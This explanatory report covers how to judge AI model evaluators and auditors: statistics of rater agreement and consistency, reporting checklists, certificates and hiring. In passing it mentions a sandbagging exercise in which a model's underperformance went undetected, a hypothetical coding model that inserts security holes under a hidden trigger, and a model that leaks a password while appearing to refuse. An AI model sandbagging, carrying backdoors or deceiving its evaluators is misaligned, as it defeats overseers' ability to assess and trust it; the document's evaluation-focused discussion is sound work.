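In the third exercise, two AI models also judged whether each agent had behaved safely. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Seah and colleagues concluded that AI judges perform worse than people. Some of their examples support this, such as one in which the AI judges considered a request to move money out of stolen accounts harmless. But the disagreement rates alone can't show that the AI judges are worse, because the human labels may also be wrong. If the annotators were wrong on 10% of tasks, a perfect judge would disagree with them on those 10%.

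*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a way to estimate each rater's errors without assuming that any rater is right. Its example used five anaesthetists' ratings of how fit 45 patients were for an anaesthetic, when nobody had an independent measure of fitness. The method works because accurate raters agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do, provided they make their mistakes independently.

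A simplified version needs only arithmetic. Suppose Firms E, F and G each examine the same 100 models and call each one flawed or sound. Assume that each firm has a single accuracy, the same for flawed and sound models, and that each is right more often than not. Two firms agree when both are right or both are wrong. If *x* is the rate at which E and F agree, *y* the rate for E and G, and *z* the rate for F and G, then:

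**E's accuracy = ½ + ½ × √[(2x − 1)(2y − 1) ÷ (2z − 1)]**

Say E and F agree on 74 models, E and G on 66, and F and G on 62. The part under the square root is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24, or 0.64, and its square root is 0.8, so E's estimated accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for F and 70% for G, without anyone knowing which models are flawed.

These estimates can also improve the verdicts. Suppose a model is equally likely to be flawed or sound, and then E calls it flawed while F and G call it sound. The chance of getting these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the model is flawed, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is sound. The chance of a flaw is therefore about 49%, only slightly below the initial 50%, even though two of the three evaluators called the model sound.

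Dawid and Skene's full method estimates each rater's error rate separately for each kind of case, which gives an auditor's detection rate and false alarm rate. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority verdict. It calculates each rater's error rates as if that guess were correct, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

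The method needs a lot of data. If F and G had agreed on 58 models instead of 62, a difference that could easily arise by chance, E's estimated accuracy would have been 99%. It needs even more data when flaws are rare. If only five of the 100 models were flawed, each firm's estimated detection rate would depend on about five models, which is the same shortage that makes track records uninformative. The method is better suited to small judgements that evaluators make by the thousand, such as whether a model's answer gives a criminal real help.

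### When evaluators make the same mistake

The main objection to all such comparisons is that evaluators with the same training and tools may agree and be wrong together. Suppose that E and F both rely on the same scanning software. Each is right about only 70 of the 100 models, but they agree on 94 because the software misleads them in the same way. G works independently and is right about 90. G then agrees with each of the others on about 66 models, and the formula produces these estimates:

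| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Firm E | 70% | 97% |
| Firm F | 70% | 97% |
| Firm G | 90% | 67% |

The formula has ranked the best firm last. With only three firms, Dawid and Skene's full method would have little or no spare data to detect the problem. A fourth firm would help, as would a few models with planted flaws.

Shared mistakes of this kind turned up in the joint exercises. One cybersecurity task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Any number of institutes could have run the task, agreed closely on the score, and all underestimated the agent, although anyone who read the transcripts could see the error message.

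AI judges have shared weaknesses too. In the second exercise, people found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable, and the AI judge passed 40 of them. It never rejected an answer that people accepted. The judge often passed answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one French test, a model that was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret said that it couldn't reveal the password but that it wasn't "Delta012". The judge accepted this as a refusal. In the third exercise, the two AI judges also tended to be more lenient than people. A majority vote among lenient judges is still likely to be lenient.

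Common standards can increase this risk. AISI expects the network's shared guidance to make evaluations easier to compare, and it probably will. But if every evaluator adopts the same procedure, their results will agree more closely whether or not the procedure is sound.

Evaluators who use different methods are less likely to miss the same flaw. Two auditors who each find 60% of flaws will together miss 16% if their mistakes are independent, but 40% if they always miss the same ones. In the sandbagging game, a second team limited to the first phase's methods might well have missed Cedar just as the first team did.

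Two separate firms may still use the same public benchmarks, evaluation software and AI judge. A client who wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask which ones each firm uses, and could ask one firm to test the model's behaviour and the other to examine its training data or internals. However, conflicting results from very different methods are harder to reconcile, because the two firms may have measured different things.

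The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier companies to bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise. It also asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. This would help in judging evaluators as well as models, because a single agreed report doesn't show which evaluator noticed what.

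### Scoring the same case twice

A client can also check an evaluator's consistency by having it score the same case on different days. If the scores are very different, at least one of them is wrong. Annotators in the second joint exercise occasionally changed their labels when they saw the same prompt again, according to Vij and colleagues.

Consistency isn't enough, because an evaluator who rates every model 5 out of 10 is perfectly consistent and useless. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise*, proposed a measure that also rewards telling cases apart. It is called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio, partly after the statistician William Cochran, who had used a similar ratio to compare measuring instruments. If an evaluator scores each case *r* times, then:

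**CWS ratio = (r × variance of the case averages) ÷ (average variance of repeated scores for the same case)**

The ratio's numerator is large when the evaluator gives different cases different scores, and its denominator is small when the evaluator gives the same case similar scores each time. Random scoring usually produces a ratio of around 1.

Suppose three evaluators rate how dangerous three models are on a scale from 0 to 10. Each evaluator sees every model twice, and the model has a different name the second time.

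| Evaluator | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Top of ratio | Bottom of ratio | CWS ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Erratic | 2, 6 | 7, 3 | 4, 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Misled | 9, 8 | 5, 6 | 1, 2 | 24.7 | 0.5 | 49 |

The steady evaluator's averages are 2, 5 and 8, which have a variance of 9. Doubling this for the two viewings gives 18. Dividing that by 2, the variance within each pair of scores, gives a ratio of 9. The erratic evaluator's averages hardly differ, and the repeated scores are far apart.

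The misled evaluator has by far the best ratio but ranks the models in the opposite order from the steady one. It may be very reliably judging danger by how alarming a model's language sounds. The ratio can't show which evaluator is right. A low ratio is a good reason to distrust an evaluator, but a high one shows only that the evaluator is responding consistently to something real.

Three models are also too few for a fair test. Someone scoring at random would get a ratio of 9 or more about one time in twenty. A client would need more cases and would have to disguise the repeats. Whole models are difficult to disguise because an auditor who has spent weeks on one will probably recognise it. Disguising repeats is much easier with short transcripts, or with AI judges that keep no memory between runs.

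### What a reviewer can check in a written report

Many clients can afford only one evaluator, so they have nothing to compare the report with. They can still ask an expert to review it if it contains enough detail.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), Canada's AI Safety Institute proposed that evaluators should report at least the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. With these details, a reviewer can catch several kinds of mistake without running the model, such as a claim that one model beats another when the gap could easily be due to chance.

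Reviewers can also look for contradictions. In the report on the third joint exercise, the statistical results show that Model E did worse as the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F was unaffected. The summary of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models. Anyone who read both passages could spot the error, but a client who relied only on the summary might have tuned the wrong model.

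A reviewer with more material can try to repeat the work. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions, and notes that evaluators of general-purpose AI had paid it little attention. Rerunning the same code can expose an invented score or a careless mistake, but it will usually repeat any error built into the code or the questions. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion therefore needs a new test with different tasks.

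*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished in July 2026, asks evaluators to keep the records that both kinds of checking need. These are the tested model's full inputs and outputs, the AI judge's assessments, the code version, and every setting the evaluators tried and rejected. The rejected settings are especially informative because they show whether an evaluator searched hard for the model's best performance or stopped at the first convenient score. The guide also asks evaluators to check a sample of the AI judge's verdicts against human ones.

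The guide also recommends preregistration, which means writing down the plan before collecting results. A reviewer can then compare the plan with the report and see whether the evaluator dropped a test with an awkward result.

The Canadian institute would have evaluators withhold dangerous technical material, ways around a model's safeguards, and enough test questions to stop developers from training on them. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more than the public, and the developer might get the full details of a weakness so it can fix it. A missing detail may therefore reflect good judgement, but the evaluator should say what is missing and why.

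Published reports have often fallen well short of these proposals. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 25 earlier works to draw up a checklist for audit reports. They then scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between October 2023 and February 2025. Each report scored 0 for no information on an item, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a thorough account, and the average was 0.86.

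| What the report should explain | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the developer chose and paid them | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports contained nothing on access and resources, and 17 contained nothing on how the evaluators were chosen or paid. These are some of the details a reader most needs to judge the evaluator. Reporting may have improved since early 2025, and developers' confidentiality rules may explain some of the gaps.

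A high score on this checklist is evidence of care, since an evaluator has to think about their assumptions to write them all down. It isn't evidence that the conclusions are correct, because Staufer and colleagues deliberately scored only how thorough the reporting was. An evaluator who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for the item on review. The highest score, 1.44, went to Google's paper on its Gemini 1.5 models, ahead of every report by an outside evaluator.

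The network's guide has a similar limit. It excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow it fully and still draw the wrong conclusion.

If Singapore's team had published its 89.9% result from the pilot exercise with a complete list of settings, including the output limit and the rule for picking out the final answer, a reviewer would have had all the facts needed to find the fault. But the reviewer might well have noticed nothing odd until another institute reported 96.4%.

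## What certificates and accreditation prove

A client can check a certificate faster than any other evidence of competence, often in minutes, but can also easily misread it. Some certificates belong to individual auditors and others to the AI companies they examine, while accreditation belongs to organisations that certify or test others. The public may also overestimate how much checking takes place. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they reach the market.

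### Certificates for individuals

ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage information technology, issues the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certificate to people who are already auditors. According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, applicants need either ISACA's certificate for information systems auditors or one of several accounting and internal audit qualifications. Applicants using the second route must also focus on auditing IT or advising on it. A chartered accountant who audits payroll software could therefore apply, while a researcher who had spent years finding flaws in frontier models would first have to earn one of these qualifications.

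ISACA's AAIA exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 33% of the exam is on governance and risk, 46% on AI operations, and 21%, or about 19 questions, on auditing tools and techniques. Testing techniques for AI are one of seven topics under operations. Most of the 23 skills ISACA lists involve evaluating a company's arrangements, such as its privacy programme, suppliers or incident handling. The list doesn't include elicitation, and the skill closest to model evaluation is checking that algorithms and models fit the company's objectives, policies and procedures.

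The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a broader certificate, the AI Governance Professional (AIGP). It has no entry requirements, according to *AIGP certification*, a guide from Training Camp, which prepares candidates for the exam. The exam's four parts cover the foundations of AI, laws and frameworks, governing AI development, and overseeing AI after release, according to InfosecTrain's *AIGP Exam Preparation Guide*. IAPP's *Certification FAQs* advises at least 30 hours of study and says the exam will stay within the published syllabus. Groves and colleagues cite IAPP's training as an example of a scheme for people who manage AI inside an organisation, and those people need different skills from an outside auditor's.

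| | AAIA | AIGP |
|---|---|---|
| Entry requirement | An existing audit or accounting qualification | None |
| Exam | 90 multiple-choice questions | 100 multiple-choice questions, about 30% tied to case studies |
| Time | 2.5 hours | 3 hours, including an optional break |
| Must candidates test a model? | No | No |

ForHumanity and the audit firm BABL AI also train AI auditors and certify them under their own programmes. When one organisation writes the syllabus, teaches it and decides who passes, a client has to judge that organisation before relying much on its certificate. The client could ask a holder of either certificate what work they had to produce for it, and whether that included testing a model and writing up the findings.

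A multiple-choice exam can still expose serious ignorance, for example with a question about what an evaluator can conclude when two models' scores differ by two tasks out of 20. But it also gives candidates a list of possible answers, which auditors often have to think of themselves. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on ARC-AGI-3, the hard part was thinking that the harness might be deleting the model's reasoning, and many people who would never have thought of that could have picked it from a list.

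Someone who knows a technique may still fail to use it, as the AI investigator in AuditBench often did. Exam questions about the technique's purpose would not have revealed this weakness.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how many flaws certified and uncertified AI auditors find. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the British government's technology department, DSIT, found that the quality of existing certificates was hard to determine and that none came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

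### Certified companies and accredited certifiers

An AI company can itself earn a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. A separate company, called a certification body, examines the system and issues the certificate if it meets the standard.

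A careless certification body could certify anyone who pays, so a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers. It includes requirements on their skills, independence, confidentiality and procedures, according to *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* by ICAEW, a British accountancy body. ICAEW adds that one person is unlikely to have all the technical, auditing, ethical, legal and industry knowledge the work needs. National accreditors can use the standard to check certifiers. One such accreditor, UKAS, has been developing accreditation based on it and on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

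Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose coding model may insert security holes under a rare condition, applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certifier finds that the developer has a procedure for testing models before release, that a named manager is responsible for it, and that records show staff following it. UKAS finds that the certifier sent qualified people and treated the developer impartially. All of them could do their jobs perfectly and the model could still have the flaw, because the developer's own test never triggered the rare condition and nobody outside the company had to look for the flaw.

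Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed also doubted that meeting the standard shows much about how well a company manages AI. One AI auditor said that a company could meet some of the criteria with either a tiny effort or an enormous one. Others thought the standard so general that two assessors in the same industry might apply it differently. A certificate is still some evidence of care, since a company with no testing procedure, and nobody responsible for one, will probably test badly.

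Accreditation to certify management systems doesn't show that a firm can test models, because a firm can be excellent at examining procedures without knowing how to uncover a model's hidden abilities. UKAS can also accredit organisations for testing and inspection, which seems closer to what the developer needs. But an accreditor needs standards to check the testing against, and DSIT found that the relevant ones were still few and narrow.

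### Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1

Many companies that sell online software already have a SOC 2 report. To produce one, an accounting firm examines the controls a company uses to keep its service secure and, if the company wishes, its controls for privacy, confidentiality and the like. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

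AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also works on insuring them. Certification includes outside tests of how the agent behaves, such as whether an attacker can manipulate it or whether it misuses its tools. A company can use both SOC 2 for the controls around its service and AIUC-1 for the agent itself.

If a company sells an AI customer service agent that can issue refunds, an accountant doing a SOC 2 examination might check that only authorised staff can change the refund system. A tester working to AIUC-1 might try to talk the agent into refunding something the customer never bought. Passing both shows more than passing either alone. With AIUC-1, somebody has at least tried to make the product misbehave, which ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers don't have to do.

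The combination is still weak evidence about whether the underlying model has a rare, hidden flaw. A coding agent could resist every attack the testers tried and still insert security holes under a condition none of them thought of. A pass also doesn't show what share of flaws the testers detect.

An insurer has an unusual reason to care about that rate, because it pays when an agent it has insured causes a loss. Over several years, it could learn from its claims which testers tend to miss expensive problems. This would work best for common, moderate losses. Brundage and colleagues, who include two people from AIUC, think insurance is most plausible for the everyday risks of using AI and less plausible for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

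### What practitioners want from a credential

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards and training for a July 2025 study. The interviewees broadly agreed that the work takes technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. They also agreed that few people have deep expertise in all three, so they preferred a team of specialists to a generalist who knows a little of each.

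The interviewees disagreed about how much of each kind of knowledge an auditor needs and how to apply it. They also disagreed about when to use the word "audit". People from fields such as finance wanted to reserve it for work with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as shorthand with clients. One interviewee thought that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, a certificate earned by testing chatbots is poor evidence that someone can test agents.

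Nearly all the interviewees saw some benefit in certification or accreditation, but they disagreed about who should run it, and many suggested their own organisation. They generally wanted support from a government or a national accreditation scheme, partly to stop people with other motives from capturing the industry. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but if many people in even this small group want their own organisation to be the certifier, buyers can expect several competing certificates.

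Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate tracks, so that a person could show expertise in one specialism without claiming it in the others. They also warn that someone who has passed a general exam may feel qualified to assess a medical or financial system and wrongly declare it safe. Separate tracks would reduce this risk, though a client hiring a team would still have to check that its members' tracks together cover everything the audit requires.

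### Why the UK started with people

DSIT had to decide whether to certify people, methods or firms. It was planning for a market of more than 524 companies, which employed about 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024.

| Option | What someone would check | DSIT's main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | A person's knowledge and skills | It relies on good training, and the profession has no clear boundaries yet |
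| Certify methods | A procedure, such as a bias audit | Good practice is still changing, and certification can be slow and expensive |
| Accredit firms | A whole organisation's competence | Standards are few, and firms offer very different services |

DSIT chose certifying professionals as the most promising place to start. It worried that certifying a method could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and that a firm with a certified method would find it harder to improve it. It also cited the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products, where approval took an average of six months to a year and the cost put many firms off. Models nearly completed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in six months, so an AI auditor's method could be out of date before it was certified.

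Accountants can already apply ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work, to AI. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) says it is still open to debate whether that standard is enough.

DSIT's objection to certifying methods partly applies to certifying people too, because an examiner has to mark some answers right and others wrong. The examiner could avoid much of this problem by testing lasting skills, such as statistics and reading transcripts, or by setting practical exams on models with planted flaws. Practical content would also meet a need. DSIT found, in research with the Alan Turing Institute, that firms were training AI auditors themselves because outside courses cost too much and had little practical use.

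DSIT also thought it might be premature to set up a regulated industry body immediately, so it began with a committee, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium. BCS, the UK's professional body for IT, leads the consortium, and its members include UKAS, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the national standards body. It started work in June 2026 for an initial year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. In that year, it is due to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements for the information auditors need from clients, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*.

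A certificate would come later. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK, the industry group that leads the consortium's industry advisers, said AI auditing would probably be the starting point. On 30 November, Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) described the roadmap as "well underway". The National Physical Laboratory had opened a Centre for AI Measurement, which could eventually give examiners firmer methods to test people on. But Buckley was still asking the government to support flexible routes to certification.

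The code and register will probably improve auditors' conduct more than their competence. A registered auditor who takes a bribe can lose their registration if someone finds out, but an honest auditor who misses a hidden flaw is much less likely to lose theirs, because most missed flaws never come to light.

In a survey reported in the Engineering Council's *Industry news*, 75% of respondents said they would trust an IT professional more if that person were on a public register and accountable to a code of conduct. BCS, which registers IT professionals, used the results to argue for more registration. The survey doesn't show whether registered professionals deserve more trust.

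### A tiered credential for frontier auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a programme for certifying auditors of the most capable models. The first tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialisms such as capability evaluation, information security, biosecurity, or control, which means keeping a model in check even if it has harmful aims. A firm could earn accreditation through its certified staff and quality management systems, and governments might require that accreditation in some contracts.

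People without the credential could take part in audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. Brundage and colleagues also want to give extra training to academic researchers, who often have the technical skills but have never done an audit. The AAIA excludes people who are good at finding flaws but have no background in accountancy or IT audit, and both ideas would help with that problem.

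Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors tick boxes and miss real dangers if standards are too rigid, and that developers shop around for a favourable opinion if standards are too loose. Standards bodies also tend to update their rules over years, while AI models change within months. Brundage and colleagues would therefore keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change. They would also create a body to audit the auditors that could revoke their credentials. One way to check an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

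Many of the co-authors work for organisations that might seek accreditation, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well, but they may also tend to define competence as what they already do. The weakest part of the plan is accrediting firms through their certified staff. If the staff exam doesn't measure the ability to find flaws, the firm's accreditation won't either, however many certified people it employs. The specialist endorsements would suit a practical exam, since an examiner could plant a different kind of flaw for each.

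### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

A certificate is informative only if good auditors are more likely to have it than bad ones. Suppose *c* is the chance that an auditor is competent, before the buyer knows about any certificate. If a share *a* of competent auditors and a share *b* of incompetent ones hold the certificate, then:

**chance that a holder is competent = ca ÷ [ca + (1 − c)b]**

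The table applies this formula to three imaginary certificates. In each case, half of all auditors are competent.

| Certificate | Competent auditors who hold it | Incompetent auditors who hold it | Chance that a holder is competent | Chance that a non-holder is competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to get | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Easy to get | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Easy to get, and veterans don't bother | 30% | 60% | 33% | 64% |

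The easy certificate is more useful for ruling out auditors who lack it than for choosing among those who have it. A buyer who insists on it will avoid many bad auditors, but four in ten holders will still be incompetent. Avoiding those bad auditors is the best argument for a modest exam in a field where, as Brown complained, clients can't tell who is legitimate.

The last row is plausible. One person told Groves and colleagues that many people "in the trenches" already had the expertise and didn't need another certificate. If the best evaluators agree and skip the certificate, holding one could become a sign of inexperience. A buyer can guard against this by checking whether auditors with a strong record on planted flaws or verified findings get the certificate.

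Retakes also make a certificate weaker evidence of competence. IAPP lets candidates try again after seven days, according to Training Camp. A candidate with a 30% chance of passing on each attempt would have a 66% chance of passing within three, if the attempts were independent. Candidates who study between attempts may deserve their eventual pass, but the certificate won't show how many attempts they needed.

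### Evidence from fingerprint examiners

The 2011 fingerprint study is one of the few direct tests of whether certified practitioners perform better. Certified examiners reached conclusions more often than uncertified ones, but their error rates did not differ significantly.

That result mildly favours certification, because an examiner who answers more questions with no more errors is more useful to a court. But a buyer would have had no good evidence that a certified examiner would make fewer mistakes.

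The study recorded far too few false matches to compare certified and uncertified examiners on that error. Examiners wrongly ruled out true matches much more often, so the lack of a clear difference there is more informative. Certification may still help by an amount too small for the study to detect.

Certified AI auditors might do better or worse than this. Fingerprint examiners all perform much the same task, and their profession has had about a century to work out how to teach it. AI auditors do many different jobs with methods that are still changing, so certifiers know less about what to teach or test. But if AI auditors vary more in skill because anyone can call themselves one, even a simple exam could screen out a lot of bad ones.

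### How credentials can make auditing worse

A credential can keep an outdated method in use. Auditors learn what is in the exam, clients ask for it, and an auditor who uses something better has to explain why. Revising the exam regularly helps, but it doesn't update the knowledge of people who have already passed. IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024), for example, described seven subject areas, while the syllabus that took effect in February 2026 has four.

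ISACA lets candidates apply for the AAIA up to five years after passing the exam, so someone who passed in 2026 could become newly certified in 2031. Once certified, they need ten hours of AI training a year. They renew every three years through further training, without retaking the exam, according to *Certification*, an entry in the American occupations database O*NET OnLine. Ten hours a year may be enough to follow changes in regulation, but it is very little for someone who has to elicit the full ability of a new generation of models. An issuer could deal with this by printing the exam date on the certificate and setting a short practical test every year.

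Entry requirements can also exclude able people. The AIGP exam costs $649 to $799, which is minor for a large consultancy but may deter a doctoral student. An accounting qualification, if required, takes far longer to obtain. Such requirements make sense for an auditor who examines a company's records, but much less for one who attacks its safeguards. If clients required the same credential for both jobs, they would lose some of the people best at finding technical flaws.

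Competition between issuers may lower standards too. Candidates want a recognised certificate with the least effort, and clients can't easily tell a hard exam from an easy one, so an issuer that fails more people may lose candidates to a rival. Organisers of forensic proficiency tests have faced the same pressure. Accreditation could help if the accreditor checks how hard the exam is as well as whether the issuer follows its own rules.

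Issuers could also test whether certified auditors detect more flaws than uncertified ones. An issuer could recruit 82 of each, with similar jobs, and have each auditor examine one model with a planted flaw. By the earlier sample-size calculation, this would usually be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 60%. Each auditor would also need to examine some clean models, to show whether the certified group was simply more inclined to report flaws. At 48 hours per model and $150 an hour, the flawed models alone would cost about $1.2 million in labour, roughly what IAPP charges 1,500 non-members to sit the AIGP exam.

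If the certified auditors found more flaws, a buyer could reasonably prefer them even if the course had taught them nothing, because the certificate would still distinguish better auditors from worse ones. An issuer that wanted to advertise its training would need a different study that randomly assigned applicants to take the course before or after the test.

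## How evaluators are hired and audit firms are chosen

Organisations that evaluate AI models have to judge job applicants' skill before seeing much of their work, much as clients have to judge the organisations. None of the four organisations described here requires a certificate in AI auditing, and three give applicants practical work to do instead.

### How four organisations hire evaluators

METR relies heavily on samples of work. According to METR's *Careers*, applicants usually face some combination of a coding test, take-home tasks, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, and METR pays for the tasks and the trial. An earlier advertisement, METR's *Research Assistant*, describes a trial lasting a few weeks. A manager can learn more from a longer trial, but many good candidates can't leave their jobs for that long. In its current advertisement for researchers, METR (2026)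 doesn't mention a degree but asks for people who know how frontier machine-learning research tends to succeed or fail, and who write software that lasts.

Apollo Research gives candidates a take-home task of two to two and a half hours, closely tied to the job, and then typically holds three one-hour interviews about the same kind of work. Its *We’re hiring* asks for a record of things built or written that "speaks louder than credentials". Its 2025 advertisement for evaluators, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, welcomed self-taught candidates, ruled out general coding puzzles, and suggested preparing by building an evaluation of an AI agent.

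The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives more weight to publications. Its job advertisement for people who attack models' safeguards, *Misuse Red Team*, lists peer-reviewed papers at leading conferences or journals as one sign of a good fit, though AISI doesn't expect any applicant to have everything on the list. Technical applicants generally do one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, according to AISI's *Careers*.

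In a job notice for evaluators, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for a two-page CV and at least a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software. Education did not count towards the experience requirement. Everyone who met the minimum went forward to the hiring official without being rated or ranked, under a fast-track hiring power for jobs with a "severe shortage of candidates". Applicants could also answer four unscored written questions.

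| | METR | Apollo Research | AISI red team | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | None named | Not required | None named | Does not count |
| Published work | None named | Good scientific writing, from any setting | Peer-reviewed papers help | None named |
| Coding test | Often | No general puzzles | Often | None listed |
| Take-home task | Often | 2 to 2.5 hours | Often | None listed |
| Trial | About 2 days, before hiring | None listed | None listed | Possibly 1 year, after hiring |

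### What each method predicts

Psychologists measure a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores are useless, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. Researchers can usually follow only the people an employer hired. These people vary less than the full group of applicants, which lowers the correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) produced lower estimates for most methods, arguing that earlier reviewers had adjusted the correlations too much.

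A validity figure *r* is easier to grasp as the chance that, of two random candidates, the one with the higher score will turn out to be the better worker. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, and the angle is in radians:

**chance of picking the better candidate = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π**

| Method | Validity in Sackett and colleagues' review | Chance of picking the better of two candidates |
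|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers by the same rules. This is the best method in the table, but interviewers using it still pick the worse of two candidates more than a third of the time. Unstructured interviews are much less accurate, and choosing by years of experience is barely better than chance.

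Employers can do better by combining methods. If structured interview and work sample scores were uncorrelated, using both would have a validity of √(0.42² + 0.33²), or 0.53, and would raise the chance of picking the better candidate to 68%. In practice the scores are correlated, so the gain is smaller.

These figures support METR's and Apollo Research's combination of tasks and job-related interviews, provided that the interviewers score every candidate by the same rules. They also support not requiring a degree. In an influential 1998 review, Schmidt and Hunter estimated the validity of years of education at only 0.10, even with the older, more generous adjustments. CAISI's reliance on experience looks weak by comparison, although its notice covered what applicants had done as well as for how long.

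### Which findings carry over to AI evaluators

Most of the studies behind such figures measured performance using supervisors' ratings. An evaluator's supervisor may never learn which flaws the evaluator missed. A hiring method could therefore predict supervisors' ratings very well but poorly predict what share of flaws evaluators find.

The job also changes faster than most. A test of job knowledge would probably lose its value soonest, because elicitation techniques go out of date quickly. A work sample is useful only while it still resembles the job. The structured interview format should last longer, because an employer can replace the questions every few months and still score all the answers consistently. General mental ability may matter more in a job that people have to keep relearning, but nobody seems to have tested this on AI evaluators.

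Averages may also understate how much a hiring decision matters. Designing a good evaluation is scientific research, and in research a few people's work is often worth far more than everyone else's. Almost anyone can write 50 questions and run them on a model, but far fewer can design a test that measures something important, stays informative as models improve, and leaves its designer little room to tune the result. If evaluation quality is this uneven, or "heavy-tailed", one applicant in ten might produce work worth 20 times as much as any of the others'. An employer whose degree requirement excluded that person would lose more than it could gain by choosing carefully among the other nine.

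METR seems to hire with something like this in mind, since it is open to paying "much higher" than its advertised range for exceptional researchers. But nobody has measured how uneven evaluators' work is. The argument also applies better to people who design tests than to people who carry out settled procedures. An auditor who checks whether a safeguard is switched on can't do that 20 times better than a competent colleague, and the client mainly needs someone who rarely makes mistakes. METR's advertisement was mainly for people to run and improve existing evaluations, and it emphasized execution and software engineering more than research science.

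### When nobody can grade the candidate

METR can ask its own researchers to mark an applicant's work. A new organisation, such as a state agency setting up an evaluation team, may have nobody who can tell a good answer from a bad one that is well written. If its first hire is a poor evaluator, that person may then choose the second.

Suppose half the applicants are good evaluators, and a good evaluator picks a good applicant 80% of the time, while a layperson or a poor evaluator picks at random. If a layperson makes the first hire and the new hire chooses the second, both hires will be good 40% of the time. If an outside expert makes the first hire instead, both will be good 64% of the time, even if the expert leaves before the second hire.

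The organisation could ask several outside experts to grade each candidate's work, because one grader's opinion may be badly off. The benefit depends on reliability, which is the correlation *ρ* between two graders' scores for the same candidates. With *k* graders whose errors are independent:

**validity = validity with perfect grading × √[kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)]**

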